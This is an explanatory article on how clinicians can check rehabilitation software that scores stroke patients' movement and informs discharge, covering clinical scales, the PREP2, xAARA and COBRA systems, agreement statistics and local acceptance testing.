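# Automated assessment and discharge in rehabilitation: how clinicians check the software

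## What rehabilitation software judges, and what discharge means

Rehabilitation is treatment that helps people regain movement, speech and independence after an injury or illness. After a stroke, in which a blockage or a bleed damages part of the brain, it consists mostly of repeated practice with physiotherapists, occupational therapists and speech therapists, first in hospital and later at home or in a clinic. Therapists assess the patient many times, because the results determine what to practise next, when the patient can go home and when treatment can stop.

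Software now does part of this assessment. Some programs count arm movements from wrist sensors, some score a movement from video, and in at least one NHS physiotherapy service the software itself ends treatment. A software judgement is any output from such a program about a patient, whether a score, forecast, recommendation or decision. To check one, a clinician has to know exactly what the program judged and what happens to the patient if the judgement is wrong.

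### One patient, from the first week to the last session

This example uses an invented patient, a 68-year-old woman who lives with her husband and whose stroke has weakened her right arm and leg. Her scores are also invented, but the tools and the order of events match ordinary stroke care.

| When | What happens | What software could judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 3 | A therapist grades her shoulder and finger strength at 3 out of 10. She needs help with most daily tasks (Barthel Index 35 of 100). | How well the arm will work at three months |
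| Week 2 | Therapists test the arm: 28 of 66 on the Fugl-Meyer Assessment, 10 of 57 on the Action Research Arm Test. | The score for each movement, from video |
| Week 5 | She can get from bed to chair with one person helping (Barthel 65). The team plans her return home. | Whether she is ready to leave the unit |
| Weeks 6 to 12 | Therapists visit her at home. | How much she uses the right arm between visits |
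| Month 3 | Fugl-Meyer 34, Action Research Arm Test 30, Barthel 90. | Whether therapy should end, and when an insurer should stop paying |

Her Fugl-Meyer score rose by 6 points, while her Action Research Arm Test score tripled and her Barthel Index came close to its maximum. A program would show that she had nearly finished rehabilitation if it tracked only the Barthel Index, but that her arm had changed little if it tracked only the Fugl-Meyer score.

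### What the scales record

The usual framework for these differences is the World Health Organization's classification of functioning. *2026 Guideline for Adult Stroke Rehabilitation and Recovery* (Richards, Ifejika and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels at which a problem can lie: body function or structure (an impairment), an activity such as dressing, and participation, meaning a person's part in work, family and community life. Our patient cannot fully straighten her elbow, so she struggles to lift a pan and so has stopped cooking for her grandchildren. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), a summary of the same guideline, calls for standardised measures at all three levels.

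The Fugl-Meyer Assessment (FMA) measures impairment. Its arm section gives up to 36 points for the upper limb, 10 for the wrist, 14 for the hand and 6 for coordination and speed, according to *Cross-Cultural Adaptation and Validation of the Japanese Translation of the Fugl-Meyer Assessment*. For most items, the therapist gives 0 if the patient cannot make the movement, 1 if she makes part of it and 2 if she makes all of it. Many of the movements look odd because they test whether she can move one joint without the others. After a stroke, lifting the arm often bends the elbow involuntarily. In *Standardized International Manual of the Fugl-Meyer Assessment of Motor Function After Stroke*, Hervé-Colas, Newton and colleagues (2026) advise assessors who are in doubt to score active voluntary movement made without help from other parts of the body.

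The Action Research Arm Test (ARAT) measures activity through 19 tasks, such as gripping a block or pinching a marble. Jordan and Stinear (2024) give the scoring rule in *Accuracy and Reliability of Remote Categorization of Upper Limb Outcome After Stroke*. A patient scores 3 for completing a task normally, 2 for completing it with compensatory movements or abnormally slowly, 1 for completing part of it, and 0 for completing none of it. *Using Inertial Measurement Units and Electromyography to Quantify Movement* gives five seconds as the limit for a normal performance and lists the trunk leaving the back of the chair as a reason to score a 2.

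The Barthel Index measures daily independence across ten items, including feeding, dressing, toilet use, walking and stairs. The points for each item depend on how much help the patient needs. *Ipsilesional arm training in severe stroke to improve functional independence (IPSI)* describes a version that gives 10 points for full independence in feeding and 15 for walking. If our patient learns to eat with her left hand, she gets all 10 points for feeding even if her right arm has not improved. That is reasonable for a scale that, according to *Functional Assessment for Acute Stroke Trials*, was first used to help plan discharge and long-term care.

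### Recovery and compensation

Therapists use "true recovery" to mean that a patient regains the movement patterns she had before the stroke. Compensation means reaching the same goal with new patterns and intact parts of the body. *Evaluating inter- and intra-rater reliability in assessing upper limb compensatory movements post-stroke* gives these definitions, which come from an expert group, the Stroke Recovery and Rehabilitation Roundtable. The standard example of compensation is a seated patient who leans her trunk forward to reach a glass because she cannot straighten her elbow.

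Caronni, Amadei and colleagues (2026), in *How deep is your recovery?*, point out that the line between recovery and compensation depends on how the task is defined. The leaning patient has recovered if the task is to move the glass, but has compensated if the task is to extend her arm. They also argue that recovery at one level usually depends on compensation at a deeper one, down to the surviving neurons that take over from dead ones. *Neurorehabilitation needs a qualitative perspective* adds that the usual definitions do not apply to participation. It is hard to say what "true recovery" of cooking for one's grandchildren would be, beyond doing it again.

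So compensation does not mean that treatment has failed, and the guideline by Richards and colleagues recommends using restorative and compensatory methods together. The distinction between restoration and compensation matters when checking software because either can produce the same rise in a score. *Robotic neurorehabilitation* makes this point about both the ARAT and the Barthel Index. *Quantifying Quality of Reaching Movements Longitudinally Post-Stroke* reports that 80–90% of clinical improvement occurs in the first eight to ten weeks and that function may improve further through compensation. Our patient's figures at month three, which show a large rise in activity and only a slight change in impairment, would fit this pattern but not prove it.

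The FMA's instructions restrict compensation, and the ARAT takes off a point for it. *Enhancing Clinician Decision-Making via Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Expert Fusion for Stroke Rehabilitation* (Ahmed and Rikakis, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that both scales largely miss how a movement is organised, but ARAT scores do hide some of this information. A score of 2 on an ARAT task can mean either a slow normal reach or a quick one in which the patient leans the trunk forward. The total hides more. A total of 38 can mean that a patient completed all 19 tasks abnormally, or that she completed twelve normally, one abnormally and six not at all. Those two patients need different therapy, and a program that outputs only the total cannot distinguish them.

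### Five degrees of delegation

Rehabilitation software varies in how much of the clinician's work it takes over, and some of it only measures. In the trial protocol *Recovering arm function in chronic stroke patients using combined anodal HD-tDCS*, patients wear a motion-sensing bracelet on each wrist for seven days. The recordings give the number of functional movements the weak arm makes and the ratio of its use to the other arm's. The therapist still decides what the ratio means for treatment, though someone had to choose which accelerations count as a functional movement.

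Scoring software rates the patient on a clinical scale. xAARA, a system built by Ahmed and Rikakis, uses video from three cameras to score an ARAT task from 0 to 3, and reports how uncertain the score is. It defers unclear cases to a clinician. In tests on 788 exercises by 88 stroke survivors, it matched the reference score, a consensus of trained therapists, 94.2% of the time.

Nobody can check a forecast on the day it is made. PREP2 is a decision tree for predicting arm function at three months. Clinicians can work through it by hand, and a program could run the same steps, which Jordan, Norrie and Stinear (2026) describe in *The Accuracy of the PREP2 Prediction Tool for Upper Limb Outcomes*. The therapist grades shoulder and finger strength out of 5 each and adds the grades. Our patient's total of 3 is below the cut-off of 5, so between days 3 and 7 the team applies a magnetic pulse to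 her scalp and looks for a response in the muscles of the weak forearm and hand. If the muscles respond, the forecast is "Good", meaning an ARAT score of 34 to 49. Otherwise it is "Limited" or "Poor", depending on the overall severity of the stroke.

She ended at 30, one category below her forecast, which would not be unusual. When clinicians in Auckland used PREP2 in routine care, 66% of 83 forecasts were right, short of the 70% threshold that Jordan and colleagues had set. Among the 22 patients who, like her, got a "Good" forecast after the magnetic test, only 27% of forecasts were right. That group is small, but a therapist who relied on the overall 66% would put too much trust in her forecast.

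A recommendation names an action that the team can refuse. For example, a program might read the week's scores and put "ready for supported discharge" beside a patient's name on the team's list. The most autonomous software makes the decision itself, and the action follows unless somebody intervenes. Flok Health's software, for instance, discharges NHS patients from physiotherapy without a clinician.

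Software's influence on discharge depends as much on what people do with its output as on the program. PREP2 only forecasts arm function, but *Early prediction of upper limb functioning after stroke using clinical bedside assessments* reports that after a hospital introduced it, stays became a week shorter and therapists changed the content of therapy. The forecast therefore influenced when people went home, though Jordan and colleagues say this did not harm functional outcomes. An auditor should find out what staff do on a busy day when the screen shows a date or a category, and classify the software by that.

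### Three events called discharge

"Discharge" can mean that a patient leaves an inpatient unit, that a course of therapy ends, or that somebody stops paying for care. Different people make these decisions, and a mistake in each harms the patient in a different way.

The hospital team decides with the patient and her family when she leaves the unit. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS in England, advises offering early supported discharge to people who can get from bed to chair alone or with help, if their home is safe. Early supported discharge means going home sooner and continuing rehabilitation there. Before the patient leaves, the team should check the home and its equipment and agree a health and social care plan with her. The specialist stroke team should see her within 72 hours of discharge. *Lost in Translation* describes a stricter functional test for leaving an inpatient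 rehabilitation facility, which requires standing and walking independently and basic self-care.

None of these conditions depends on how well she moves her weak arm. Even if a program scored her ARAT with perfect accuracy, the score would help very little in judging whether her husband can get her to the toilet at night. If she leaves too early, she loses nursing care and the people nearby who could help when she falls. She should not lose therapy, because NICE wants it to continue after supported discharge at the same intensity as in hospital.

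The treating therapist normally decides with the patient when a course of therapy ends. NICE's test is whether rehabilitation still helps her achieve her treatment goals. Richards and colleagues treat rehabilitation as a process with no defined endpoint, and the American Heart Association's summary calls for periodic assessment after discharge to pick up decline or new problems. Under the two guidelines, the end of therapy is therefore provisional, and therapy can resume if she needs it. A patient whose therapy stops too soon loses the improvement she would still have made. She also loses regular contact with a professional who might notice her getting worse, and that loss is harder to see in data because nobody is measuring her any more.

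The payer, typically an insurer, decides when payment ends. This is a separate event mainly where insurance pays for care by the day or the session, and NHS patients seldom face it in this form. If an insured patient's clinicians believe she needs more treatment after payment ends, she must appeal, pay for it herself or go without. The end of payment can therefore bring about both of the other discharges before anyone has judged her ready for either. Disputes over when US insurers stopped paying involve discharge dates predicted by a program called nH Predict.

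A vendor's claim that a product "predicts readiness for discharge" is incomplete, because discharge can mean leaving a hospital unit or ending therapy. Data on when past patients left a unit don't show when their therapy stopped helping, and those dates may reflect what insurers were willing to pay for.

### How developers report that a judgement is right

Developers support their claims with a handful of statistics, and the PREP2 results are enough to explain most of them. Jordan and colleagues compared four forecast categories with four outcomes. Folding "Excellent" and "Good" into one group, and "Limited" and "Poor" into another, gives these counts of patients:

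| | Arm did well | Arm did badly | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast: well | 58 | 14 | 72 |
| Forecast: badly | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Total | 58 | 25 | 83 |

*Agreement* is the share of cases in which the two columns of judgement match: 58 plus 11 out of 83, or 83%.

*Kappa* corrects agreement for chance. Most forecasts were favourable and most patients did well, so forecasts assigned at random in the same proportions would have matched the outcome 64.6% of the time. Kappa is the agreement above that level divided by the maximum possible agreement above it. Here that is (0.831 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

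*Sensitivity* is the share of people with a condition whom the test correctly identifies. If the condition is a bad outcome for the arm, PREP2 identified 11 of 25 patients, a sensitivity of 44%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly clears, here 58 of 58, or 100%. The overall agreement of 83% doesn't show that PREP2 missed more than half of the patients who did badly. If a developer instead defined the condition as a good outcome, the two figures would swap, and the developer could advertise a sensitivity of 100%.

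For scales with several steps, many researchers use a *weighted kappa*, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. It is usually higher than plain kappa, so readers need to know which one a paper reports. Ahmed and Rikakis report a kappa of 0.934 for xAARA, along with 94.2% agreement. With four possible scores, each used about as often by the software as by the therapists, chance alone would produce at least 25% agreement, so plain kappa could not exceed roughly 0.92. The published figure is probably weighted, although their table does not label it that way.

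A *reliability coefficient*, most often the intraclass correlation coefficient, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients rather than from error. It depends heavily on how much the patients in the study differ from one another. Suppose random error has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the patients' true scores have a standard deviation of 20, the coefficient is 400 / (400 + 16), or 0.96. In a more uniform group with a standard deviation of 8, it is 64 / (64 + 16), or 0.80, even though the therapists are just as accurate.

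A high reliability coefficient for the FMA also doesn't guarantee that raters will give a patient the same score. Hervé-Colas and colleagues report coefficients of at least 0.95 for the arm section, but in the studies they reviewed, 70% of raters' total scores agreed only when differences of 1 to 3 points were counted as agreement. Two measures expressed in points on the scale are more useful for a single patient. The standard error of measurement is the typical random error in the patient's score, and the minimal detectable change is the smallest change that such error is unlikely to explain.

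## How software turns a patient's movement into a score

In week 2 a therapist watches our patient lift a wooden block from the table to a shelf, one of the ARAT's grasping tasks, and scores it 2. To score the same lift, software has to record it, find the arm in the recording, divide the movement into phases, reduce each phase to numbers and convert the numbers into a score. Some systems also report how certain the score is and pass doubtful cases to a clinician. Each step uses only the output of the previous one, so if the camera misses her hand for a second, the software can produce a wrong score that looks no different from a correct one.

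### From the recording to the score

A camera's position matters as well as its quality. *Data Acquisition Through Participatory Design for Automated Rehabilitation Assessment* (2025), by the group behind xAARA, explains that therapists usually watch the start of an arm movement from the affected side. The group's earlier two-camera set-up covered 15 tasks, but its limitations kept them from automating the ARAT. xAARA uses three synchronised cameras: one on the affected side, one above, and one on the opposite side with a 2.5× zoom on the hand and fingers.

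Next, a program estimates where the joints are in each video frame. *Steps to Facilitate the Use of Clinical Gait Analysis in Stroke Patients* compared a one-smartphone system with laboratory cameras that track markers on the body. In eight stroke patients, the typical error in hip, knee and ankle angles was at most 4.6 degrees. The two systems agreed better on movements visible from the side than on those visible from the front. An error of a few degrees can change the score when a joint stops close to a cut-off, but it hardly matters for a knee that bends freely.

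Worn sensors measure rotation and acceleration directly, so the software doesn't have to search for joints, but it does have to clean the signals. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving precision assessment of functional clinical scores for upper extremity*, fitted 120 stroke patients with two armbands and a glove to score FMA items. They smoothed out noise, stretched or compressed every movement to 300 readings because their neural network requires inputs of equal length, and subtracted the average from each signal. The resizing gives a three-second reach and a nine-second reach the same duration, and subtracting the average removes any posture the patient held from start to finish. An ARAT program that cleaned its signals this way could lose much of the difference between a 2 and a 3, which sometimes depends on speed alone.

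The software then splits the movement into phases. xAARA uses four for each ARAT task: getting into position, grasping, carrying the object and releasing it. This helps distinguish a patient who leans forward but grips normally from one who reaches normally but cannot open her fingers. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, a therapist with a timer marked the start and end of each movement to within half a second, so their system still needs a therapist in the room, even though it calculates the score itself.

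From each phase the software extracts features, measured quantities such as peak speed or the range of a joint angle. *An intelligible AI-driven decision support system for poststroke mobility assessment* describes a walking study of 100 stroke patients that extracted 680 features from every pair of strides. Swanson, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Exercise repetition rate measured with simple sensors at home*, tested whether a single feature, the rate at which 41 people repeated certain exercises, could be used to estimate their arm FMA scores. Measuring repetition rate requires only cheap sensors, but a patient who leans her trunk might repeat an exercise as fast as one who extends her elbow. Many newer systems have no list of features. Their developers train a neural network on scored examples, and the network learns whatever patterns separate the scores, including patterns unrelated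 to the arm.

The final model turns the features into a probability for each possible score, for example 5% for a 1, 65% for a 2 and 30% for a 3. The program reports the most probable score, and that score's probability is the program's confidence. A program is well calibrated if about 65% of the scores it gives with 65% confidence are right.

Under a simple deferral rule, the software passes every case below a confidence threshold, such as 80%, to a therapist. Raising the threshold gives the therapist more work and usually leaves fewer errors among the cases the software keeps. The rule works only if the software's errors fall mostly among its low-confidence cases. To show that they do, a developer has to report both the share of cases the software keeps and its error rate on those cases.

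### What cameras, worn sensors and robots can record

| Device | What it can record | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video cameras | Posture of the whole body, including the trunk; the object and whether it reaches the target | Anything behind the body, the table or the object; grip force |
| Worn motion sensors | Rotation and acceleration of each body part that carries a sensor, in any light and at home | Body parts without a sensor; the object, and so whether the task succeeded |
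| Rehabilitation robots | Position of the robot's moving parts and, with force sensors, how hard the patient pushes or grips | Body parts outside the device; movements that the device does not allow |

Trunk movement is a good test of a device, because a patient whose back leaves the chair should get a 2 on an ARAT task even if the block reaches the shelf. A wrist sensor does not measure the trunk. *IMU-Based Monitoring for Assistive Diagnosis and Management of IoHT*, a review of motion sensors in health care, describes a team that classified arm movements best with seven sensors on the weak arm and trunk. Another team in the review used wrist sensors alone to estimate the FMA, with a normalised error of 18.2%. Assuming that percentage refers to the full 66-point range, the typical error was about 12 points, twice the 6 points our patient gained between week 2 and month 3.

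A smartphone is the easiest camera to take into a patient's home. In *Smart Stroke Rehabilitation and Scoring Framework using Artificial Intelligence and Smartphone*, Tang, Stevens and colleagues (2025) scored 14 of the 30 FMA items from smartphone video, with an average accuracy of 88.6%. The system cannot produce a total score because it leaves out the other 16 items. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and since February 2026 it has no longer been under consideration at the journal that received it.

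Robots measure position and force more directly than cameras do, but only where the patient touches them. A robot that holds the patient's hand may record a perfect path even when she moves her hand by leaning. If the robot also assists the movement, the software has to separate her contribution from the motor's. Researchers often combine devices to fill such gaps. *Multimodal Information Fusion for Control of Rehabilitation Robots in Motor Dysfunction* describes one team that used an optical tracker with pressure sensors to record hand posture and grip force during two-handed training. A clinician still needs evidence that links such measurements to a clinical scale before using them as scores.

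### How xAARA combines its models

Ahmed and Rikakis enrolled 105 stroke survivors aged 23 to 93, who performed the ARAT under a therapist's supervision. Two physiotherapists from a group of five independently scored each recording. They scored the whole task and each phase, and marked which of twelve movement-quality problems they saw. The main results cover the 88 patients with complete annotations. *Automated ARAT Scoring Using Multimodal Video Analysis* (2025), an earlier paper by Ahmed and Rikakis, used 500 video segments and listed the small dataset as a limitation. The xAARA preprint is unfinished, with placeholders among its references, so its figures may change.

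xAARA contains 692 component models, of which 198 score whole tasks, 62 score phases and 432 detect movement-quality problems. Some models work from joint positions, some from the appearance of the video and some from hand-picked measures such as smoothness and how far the hand opens. The system multiplies their probabilities:

P(k) = ∏ pₘ(k) / Σⱼ ∏ pₘ(j)

Here pₘ(k) is the probability that model m assigns to score k. xAARA multiplies these probabilities across all models with an entropy below 0.95, then divides by the sum over all four scores so that the results add up to 1. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability. On xAARA's normalised scale, it is 0 when one score gets all the probability and 1 when each of the four scores gets 25%.

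The table applies the formula to our patient's lift, with three models and assumed probabilities:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| Score 1 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.030 |
| Score 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.744 |
| Score 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.223 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.68 | 0.82 | 1.00 (excluded) | 0.49 |

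Models A and B both rate a 2 as the most likely score, so the combined probability of a 2 is higher than either model's own. That is reasonable if the two models use independent evidence. If they tend to make the same errors, their agreement adds no evidence, but the formula still raises the confidence. Ten models that each give 70% to a 2 and 30% to a 3 produce a combined confidence of 99.98%, even if all ten are copies of one model.

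The 198 task models in xAARA all work from recordings of the same lift, so their errors probably overlap. Ahmed and Rikakis describe the component models as calibrated, but the published formula doesn't correct for overlap. The entropy test doesn't correct for it either, because it removes models like C, which would not have changed the result anyway.

The 94.2% accuracy is for whole tasks, where most errors were mix-ups between scores of 2 and 3. Accuracy for individual phases was 81.3%.

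In ordinary use, the accuracy may be lower than 94.2%. The two therapists disagreed on 124 of the 904 tasks they both scored (13.7%). Ahmed and Rikakis analysed those tasks separately and found that the software matched either therapist only about half the time. The preprint implies, but does not state, that the 94.2% applies only to tasks on which the therapists agreed. If so, the software would match any one therapist about 88% of the time across all the tasks (0.863 × 94.2% + 0.137 × 50%).

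The preprint puts more emphasis on the finding that the software's score matched at least one of the two therapists' scores on every disputed task. This is a weak test, because when one therapist gives a 2 and the other a 3, software that picks either number passes. A plain product of the models, without the calibrated ensemble, also passed every time, matching the same therapist on 98.4% of the disputed tasks.

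### How much the labels contributed

The accuracy of a model trained on scored examples is limited by the accuracy of the scores. Ahmed and Rikakis estimated the uncertainty in therapists' scores in nats, a unit of entropy. Complete uncertainty among four possible scores is 1.386 nats. The average uncertainty was 0.459 when a single therapist followed the standard protocol, 0.147 when two therapists reviewed recordings from several angles, and 0.036 when the two also scored each phase.

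They then trained the same models on the standard single-therapist labels and on the improved labels. Accuracy rose from 78.6% with the standard labels to 87.4% with the improved ones. For developers, this is the most useful result in the preprint because it suggests that paying therapists to score more carefully can raise accuracy more than a new model design can.

The size of the gain is less certain than it looks, because the preprint does not state whether both versions were tested against the same reference scores. If each was tested against its own labels, part of the improvement came from using cleaner labels in the test. The kappas, 0.615 and 0.847, suggest that the tests differed. Rearranging the kappa formula gives the agreement expected by chance, which is 44% for the standard labels and 18% for the improved ones. Those figures should be close if the exercises and reference scores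 were the same. Alternatively, the 0.847 may be a weighted kappa, as the full system's 0.934 probably is. The preprint also gives 78.6% as the accuracy of a model that used video appearance alone, which may be a coincidence or may mean that the two versions differed in more than their labels.

### Whether xAARA's confidence fits its errors

Ahmed and Rikakis claim that the system "reliably knows when it knows". Their evidence is that average normalised entropy fell from 0.599, for a single model trained on one clinician's scores, to 0.023 for the full system. Low entropy shows only that the system is confident, so testing the claim requires comparing its confidence with its errors.

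With four possible scores, the maximum entropy is 2 bits, so 0.023 on the normalised scale is 0.046 bits per exercise. A calibrated system with this little uncertainty makes the most errors when two scores are equally likely on a few exercises and it is certain about the rest. Each uncertain exercise then has one bit of entropy and is scored wrongly half the time. In 1,000 exercises, 46 could be uncertain in this way and the other 954 certain, which gives 23 errors. Spreading the uncertainty evenly across all the exercises gives only about 5. The reported accuracy of 94.2% means 58 errors per 1,000, or two and a half times the maximum for a calibrated system.

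This would prove overconfidence if both figures described the same predictions, but the preprint does not show that they do. Both cover the same 88 patients and the complete system, but they seem to come from different runs of cross-validation, in which developers train the models on some groups of patients and test them on the group left out. The entropy comes from a run with three groups, and the accuracy apparently from one with five. This difference alone seems unlikely to explain the gap, because with three groups the models train on fewer patients and would normally make more errors.

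Multiplying overlapping models could plausibly explain confidence this high, but my best guess is that the confidence is an unsafe basis for approval in either direction. A calibration table, which groups predictions by stated confidence and gives the share that were right in each group, would settle the matter. The preprint's results do not include one.

### When xAARA passes a case to a clinician

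xAARA's deferral rules rely less on confidence than on three checks, which its developers call gates. The compatibility gate tests whether the task score, phase scores and movement problems fit together under rules agreed with therapists. The coherence gate tests whether the same combination also occurs in other patients. The observability gate tests whether the recording contains enough evidence at every level. The system puts incompatible results on a review list, marks poorly observed ones as short of data and refers unfamiliar combinations to experts.

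If the most probable score has a probability below 50%, the system uses its full set of models to try to correct the result. The methods section does not specify a confidence level at which a therapist takes over.

The 50% threshold is also badly suited to catching the most common error. If the software divides the probability between only a 2 and a 3, one of them always gets at least 50%, so the result passes. Even a split of 51% for "normal" and 49% for "abnormal" passes. With average entropy as low as 0.046 bits, at most 4.6% of exercises could fall below the threshold anyway.

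A department that wants to use xAARA would need to know how many cases it will send back for review. Ahmed and Rikakis write of sending the ambiguous 14–18% of cases to review, but those percentages are the shares of tasks and phases on which their two therapists disagreed. The software cannot find ambiguous cases that way for a new patient, because there are no therapists' scores to compare. An audit classed 10.8% of the distinct combinations of results as invalid and routed them to review, but that is a share of combinations, not of patients. The preprint also does not report how accurate the software was on the cases it did not send to review. No recording failed the observability gate, so the study provides little evidence of what the system does when a sleeve covers the hand or a camera slips.

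### Four outside clinicians and the top score

Four clinicians who knew the ARAT but had not helped develop xAARA each reviewed 100 of its assessments. All four agreed with every score of 0 or 1. On average, they agreed with 98.8% of the 2s and 67% of the 3s, though agreement on the 3s ranged from 46.7% to 81.8% between clinicians.

Since 3 is the highest possible score, a clinician who rejected a 3 must have thought that the software had scored the patient too high. The clinicians also reviewed the software's scores instead of scoring the recordings blind. People tend to be influenced by an answer they have already seen, so blind scoring might have produced less agreement than 67%.

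The gap between this result and the 94.2% may come from the reference scores. The therapists who scored the training recordings used a scheme they had helped to design, while the outside clinicians had only a one-hour orientation. If the outside clinicians have a stricter idea of "normal", software that reproduces the original therapists' standard will seem too generous to them. A hospital that buys the system could have the same problem, because its clinicians did not help to design the scheme either.

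This weakness does the most harm when movement looks almost normal, because that is when teams often consider ending therapy. Suppose the software gives a patient 3 on all 19 tasks, for a perfect 57. If a clinician would change a third of those scores to 2 (an assumption based on the average), the patient's total would be about 51. The patient would still move slowly or compensate on at least six tasks, but a therapist who saw a score of 57 would have no reason to look for these problems.

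### COBRA measures distance from normal movement

Collecting scored recordings from hundreds of stroke patients is expensive. In *Quantifying Impairment and Disease Severity Using AI Models Trained on Healthy Subjects*, Yu, Kaku and colleagues (2023) avoided this by training their system, COBRA, only on 25 healthy adults. COBRA learned to recognise which basic action an arm is performing, such as reaching for an object or carrying it. They then applied it to 51 stroke patients and four other healthy people doing nine everyday activities, including brushing their teeth and putting on glasses.

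COBRA's score is the model's average confidence in the actions it recognises:

COBRA = (1/n) Σ maxₖ pᵢ(k)

The sum runs over the n moments that the model classifies as reaching, repositioning or carrying, and maxₖ pᵢ(k) is the probability of the most likely action at moment i. The more a patient's movement differs from the healthy examples, the lower the model's confidence and the score. Confidence at any single moment is too noisy to use, so the method averages over many moments.

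Yu and colleagues report in their results section that COBRA scores had a correlation with the FMA of 0.814 for worn sensors and 0.736 for video, and they give slightly higher figures in the abstract. With correlations of this size, COBRA can distinguish severely affected patients from mildly affected ones, but an individual patient's score has a lot of error. FMA scores in the test group had a standard deviation of 16.2 points, so if the relation is linear, an FMA score estimated from COBRA would typically be off by about 9 points with sensors and 11 with video. Some of that error might cancel out when comparing one patient's scores over time, but the study did not test whether COBRA tracks such change.

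COBRA uses the model's confidence as the patient's score, whereas xAARA uses low confidence to warn that a score may be wrong. In COBRA, anything that makes the recording harder to interpret therefore makes the patient look more impaired. In a table-top task, participants who moved dark objects scored lower because those objects are harder to detect on video. Analysing dark and light objects separately raised the correlation with the FMA from 0.615 to 0.679 and 0.756. Blurred video also lowered the scores. Developers can correct for causes they know about, but a dim treatment room would also lower patients' scores, and the clinic could not identify the cause from the scores alone.

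A therapist also cannot tell from COBRA's score what is wrong with the movement. A shoulder stiff from old arthritis could lower the score as a stroke does. A bad recording makes the patient look worse, so COBRA's errors tend to be safer for discharge decisions than xAARA's. NYU Langone Health, where some of COBRA's developers work, says the software is for research use only and plans to test it in hundreds of stroke patients.

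### Two sensor models and how their developers tested them

Zhou and colleagues report higher accuracy for their model than seems possible from COBRA's correlations. The model matched the therapist on 92.66% of item scores, and its total score had a typical error of 2.40 points. The total covers 27 of the 33 arm items. The developers left out the reflex items, grip strength and two of the three coordination and speed items, so the maximum is 54 instead of 66.

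The item accuracy makes the total look more reliable than it is. If 7.3% of items were wrong by one point each, and the errors were as likely to be too high as too low, they would partly cancel and the total would be off by about 1.4 points. The actual error is 2.40 points, so some items were wrong by two points, or errors in the same patient tended to go in the same direction.

A bigger concern is that the same patients may appear in both the training and test data. The developers had 222 recordings from 120 patients, because 102 patients came back after three weeks, and they used three quarters of the data for training. The paper does not state that both recordings of a patient stayed on the same side of the split. If the developers assigned recordings at random, about 70% of the test recordings came from patients whose other session was in the training data. The model could then score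 well partly by recognising a patient's habits, which would not help with a new patient.

They also filled in missing signals, about 2% of the total, with averages from other recordings that a therapist had given the same score. If they did this before splitting the data, some test signals contained information about the correct score. The effect is probably small because so few signals were missing. But a clinic could not repeat this step, since it would need to know the score in advance.

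In *Deep Learning–Based Automated Clinical Gait Assessment From Kinematic Data*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 51 stroke patients and 18 healthy people walking with 17 sensors on the body. They were more careful about splitting the data, and put all of each person's recordings in either the training set or the test set. Two experienced physiotherapists agreed on reference scores for 13 items of the Wisconsin Gait Scale, which rates walking problems from video. For stroke patients, the model matched the reference item score exactly 75.4% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.625 or 0.660 depending on the weighting.

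That is the lowest accuracy among these scoring systems, but it is probably closer to what a clinic would see with a new patient than the 92.66% from the armband study. The model did poorly on the items for outward rotation of the leg and rotation of the pelvis, which Gu and colleagues attribute partly to sensor placement. On one item, its accuracy was 80.4% but its quadratic weighted kappa was only 0.357, which can happen when most patients have the same score and a model gains accuracy by predicting that score.

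The model did better than four final-year physiotherapy students, who averaged between 56% and 67%. Gu and colleagues do not claim that it matches experts, and they note that their two physiotherapists were more consistent than the model. The study had no data from another site and included few patients with severe walking problems. Its patients came from local self-help groups, an average of nine years after their strokes, so it provides little evidence of the model's accuracy in the first weeks, when a hospital team is deciding whether someone can go home.

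## Checking a score, and a change in score, before relying on it

A rehabilitation department can seldom learn from a developer's paper how well a program will score its own patients, because the patients, rooms, cameras and therapists are all likely to differ from those in the paper. To find out, the department can run a local acceptance test. It runs the software on a sample of its own patients, compares the scores with its therapists' scores, and rejects the software if the differences are too large. Staff should write the whole plan, including the results that would count as a failure, before they record anyone.

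If the software will also track recovery, the department needs to know how much a patient's score varies when the patient has not changed. That takes a separate set of measurements. On the FMA, this variation is often larger than the gains therapists hope to see.

### Intended use and patients

The plan begins with how staff will use the score, because the same program could pass a test for one use and fail it for another. A therapist who uses item scores to choose exercises needs those scores to be correct. A program that flags patients whose total has stopped rising can tolerate some wrong item scores if the errors cancel out, or at least stay the same from one visit to the next.

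The test patients should resemble the people who will use the software, and the simplest way to get them is to record everyone who attends over a set period. Research studies are often more selective. *Interrater reliability of the Fugl-Meyer Motor assessment in stroke patients* (Wiesner, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) started with the first 72 available recordings from a Swiss drug trial and ended up with 50. Some were excluded because they were incomplete or did not show the whole test. Excluding these makes sense in a study of whether two people agree, but software in a clinic also has to deal with patients who slide out of the camera's view. A local test should keep those recordings and count a missing score as a failure.

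Hervé-Colas and colleagues note that evidence on the FMA itself is limited for people with cognitive impairment, aphasia (loss of language), neglect (not noticing one side of the body or room) or strokes on both sides of the brain. A department that treats such patients should either deliberately recruit them for the check or state in the intended use that the software is not for them.

If the vendor first adjusts the software to local recordings, the test cannot include any patient who appears in them, even with a recording from a later visit.

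### Blind scoring by two therapists

Two therapists then score each patient without seeing the software's result or each other's scores. They also should not know whether a recording comes from early or late in treatment, because people expect patients to improve. Wiesner and colleagues hid the patients' earlier scores from the assessors and discarded any recording in which the examiner's score sheet was visible.

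Routine records are a poor substitute for blind scores. *Quantifying Discharge Recommendations for Adults Post-stroke During Acute Hospitalization*, a conference abstract, reports a kappa of 0.86 between physiotherapists' and occupational therapists' discharge recommendations across 10,684 hospital stays. Therapists on the same ward usually discuss their patients and can read each other's notes, which may explain some of the agreement.

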